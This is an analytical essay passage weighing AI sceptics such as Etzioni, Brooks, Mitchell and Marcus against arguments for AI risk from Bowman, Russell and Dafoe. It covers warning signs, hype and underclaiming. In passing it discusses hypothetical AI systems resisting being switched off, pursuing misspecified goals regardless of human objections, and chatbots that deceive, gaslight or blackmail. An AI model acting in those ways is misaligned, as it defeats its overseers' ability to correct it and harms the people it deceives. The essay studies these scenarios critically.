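Etzioni claims in his 2020 article that there would be "ample time" after a canary died to design off-switches and decide what AI must not do. But he doesn't estimate how much time there would be or how long this work would take. His critic objects that preparation could take many years, and that Etzioni chose the canaries because they would signal that major breakthroughs were near.

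Brooks argues that people will have a long warning and time to adapt, because less belligerent machines will come before any machine that wants to destroy humanity, and merely annoying ones will come before those. He adds that new technology spreads slowly because factories and vehicles stay in use for decades. This is persuasive for robots but less so for language models, because, as Brooks himself notes, deploying new code costs almost nothing.

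Etzioni also objects that planning for very unlikely disasters resembles Pascal's wager, in which the threat of infinite punishment justifies believing in God however unlikely it is that God exists. He says the same reasoning could justify nearly anything. His critic answers that the probability of an AI disaster is not tiny, and that people wear seat belts to guard against much less likely events.

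The sceptical argument itself leaves room for a probability that is far from tiny. Suppose someone is 80% sure that networks lack understanding, 80% sure that scaling will not fix this if so, and 80% sure that general AI is remote if both are true. The argument then supports a remote date with a probability of

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%

General AI could be far off for other reasons, so the remaining 49% is not the probability that it is near. But someone with these beliefs needs further evidence before treating the chance of an early arrival as negligible.

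### Whether harm requires understanding

Brooks also argues that the dangerous machine in Bostrom's and Russell's scenarios could not exist. In the best-known scenario, an AI told to make paper clips converts everything it can reach into paper clips. Brooks replies that no program could be smart enough to subvert human society yet fail to understand the problems it was causing.

He may be right about that, but the scenario does not require such a failure. A swindler can understand how a victim will suffer and carry on anyway. Dafoe and Russell argue that the danger comes from a powerful process pursuing badly chosen objectives, which requires neither malice nor consciousness. The machine could predict human objections accurately and give them no weight.

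Mitchell argues that intelligence and values cannot be separated, and she rejects what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. In an interview with Harris (2021), in *Existential risk from AI*, she bet that no machine could reach human-like intelligence without growing up in a human social world. When Harris raised the case of intelligent sociopaths, Mitchell replied that even they have emotions and grew up among other people.

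Current language models are a partial test of her bet. They have no childhood or body, yet they are good at a very wide range of intellectual work, which suggests that growing up among people is less essential than she thought. But they learned from an enormous amount of human writing and from human feedback, which might count as a kind of socialisation. Even if it does, a machine that has learned what people value does not necessarily act on it.

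Her 2019 essay borrows a related prediction from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. He suggested that a thinking computer might be slow at sums because the part that thinks would have no access to the fast circuits underneath, just as people cannot use their own neurons to add up a grocery bill. GPT-4's mistakes in base 9 fit this prediction surprisingly well. But GPT-4 could also get around the limitation by writing a program and having the computer run it. A machine can therefore have some human limitations and still combine its reasoning with a computer's speed.

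In their interview, Harris also raised a subtler possibility with Mitchell, that a machine might achieve the objective people gave it in a way nobody had foreseen, with disastrous side effects. Mitchell called this a good counterargument. Her own examples were the environmental harm from Bitcoin, which its inventors may not have expected, and the stock market's "flash crash". She considered giving autonomy to machines that are "not intelligent at all" a much greater threat than superintelligence.

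By her own account, machines can do serious harm without understanding anything. Different harms have different requirements. Trading programs can crash a market because they are fast and have access to it, whereas a system that resisted being switched off would have to plan ahead and predict what people will do. If models couldn't do those things, that would be a good reason to expect less danger from systems resisting shutdown. But a model could do both and still not understand language in Bender and Koller's sense, since they define understanding by how words connect to a speaker's intentions, not by what a system can accomplish.

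Shortcuts could even make sufficiently capable systems more dangerous. Bowman cites the concern that a small flaw in what a powerful system has learned about its objective could be catastrophic. A goal that merely coincides with the intended one during training would earn the same reward, much as classifying stars by their position earned the same score as classifying them by their shape.

### Underclaiming and hype

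Bowman says researchers are "underclaiming" when they make the best current systems look less capable than they are. His main example is that researchers kept citing Jia and Liang's 2017 result. One award-winning paper from 2020 cited it to support a statement about "current deep learning systems".

Bowman thinks underclaiming does harm in two ways. Some researchers may play down what AI can do, hoping to discourage companies from using harmful systems. But a company that finds a system useful will stop trusting critics who insist that it does not work, and may then ignore their correct warnings that it is biased. Underclaiming also makes it harder to prepare for more capable systems, because governments and researchers need to see progress coming well in advance. Bowman mentions Ng's Mars comparison as an example of the complacency he fears.

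Bowman does not claim that catastrophe is likely. He calls the arguments for it inconclusive, but says that simple attempts to refute them have failed. He adds that if the fears are mistaken, showing this would also be valuable because it would free money and attention for other problems.

He proposes that anyone who reports a model's failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is significantly less capable than the best current models, and whether the test was deliberately set up to trick that model or a similar one. He suggests no matching rule for successes. Researchers usually check that a new generation of models can repeat the successes of the last one but seldom check whether it repeats the failures.

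Marcus's account of Jia and Liang meets most of this standard. He wrote within months of their study, when the 16 models he mentioned were still close to the best available. But he did not mention that the main test used whichever decoy hurt each model most, which made the drop larger. Mitchell's 2018 essay does worse because it refers only to "programs" that read documents, so readers can't tell which ones they were or how old they were.

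An example in Narayanan and Mitchell's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype* shows why the kind of system matters. Mitchell had asked ChatGPT to draw a room without an elephant. It failed, but assured her that there was no elephant in the picture. Narayanan explained that the chatbot and the image generator were separate programs, so the chatbot could not see the image. The false assurance came from the way engineers had connected the programs, and a different design could prevent it.

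The sceptics considered exaggerated claims the bigger problem. Marcus feared that broken promises would bring another "AI winter", a collapse in funding like the one in the 1970s. He later gave an example in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an article for Nautilus. The deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. Marcus wrote that, six years later, deep learning had not replaced any radiologists.

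Ng considered the talk of killer AI itself the harmful exaggeration. He said it was already leading policymakers to waste resources on a phantom. In a 2017 talk reported by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, he added that it was covering up a more serious problem, job losses.

Bowman agrees that hype is harmful, and thinks it is probably worst in company publicity and the media. His rule is compatible with fighting hype, because saying which model failed, and how, corrects an inflated claim just as well as a sweeping statement about deep learning does. The sceptics had good evidence of broken promises, but the AI winter that Marcus feared has not come in nearly nine years. Hinton's mistake about radiologists shows that experts can expect too much of AI too soon, but not that expecting too little is harmless.

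### What the sceptics said later

In March 2022, Marcus still argued that the measures that improved as networks grew, such as accuracy in predicting the next word, did not capture "genuine comprehension". In one of his examples, GPT-3 was given a story about someone who adds a little grape juice to cranberry juice, and it wrote that the person drank it and died. He called scaling laws mere observations that might stop holding, and thought that deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns. His warning about scaling laws was reasonable, since nobody had shown that they must continue, but he was wrong to suggest that progress was about to stall.

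Brooks still emphasises the difference between performance and competence. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes him as saying that AI is not on the verge of eliminating coding as a job, or of replacing scientists or the world's drivers. These predictions are more cautious than his 2017 claim that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student after one month of classes. By 2023, GPT-4 could work out, nearly three quarters of the time, what a short Python program would return. His newer predictions concern whole occupations, which can survive long after machines learn to do much of the work. Brooks also keeps score of the dated predictions he made on 1 January 2018, most recently in a scorecard for 1 January 2026, which makes his record easier to check than that of most forecasters.

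Mitchell continues to reject claims that superintelligence is near. In September 2025 she criticised Thomas Friedman's New York Times columns warning of its approach. The Decoder reports in *Melanie Mitchell accuses NYT columnist Thomas Friedman of "magical thinking" about AI* that she said his claims lacked scientific evidence. Friedman had written about AI teaching itself new languages and chatbots pursuing hidden agendas. Mitchell replied that training data could explain such cases and that others had already debunked them.

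An example of AI misbehaviour stops being evidence of danger if it is debunked, but not if the behaviour is traced to training data. A chatbot that learned deception from human writing still deceives people. Mitchell takes such behaviour seriously. In July 2025 she wrote a column for *Science* about why chatbots misbehave, which her newsletter introduces under the title "Lying, gaslighting, & blackmailing".

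Her emphasis has shifted since 2018, when she pointed to systems that gave wrong answers after small changes. By October 2025 she was looking beyond accuracy to ask whether reasoning models abstract and reason like humans. In June 2026 she published an essay in The Yale Review titled "Jagged Intelligence: The dangerous unknowns at the heart of LLMs" (large language models). She still thinks intelligence depends on social life, and in a 2025 interview with Nordell, in *Who We Are To Each Other*, she discussed why having a body is tied to morality. That view was always her main reason for doubting Russell's scenario, and better benchmark scores do not directly test it.
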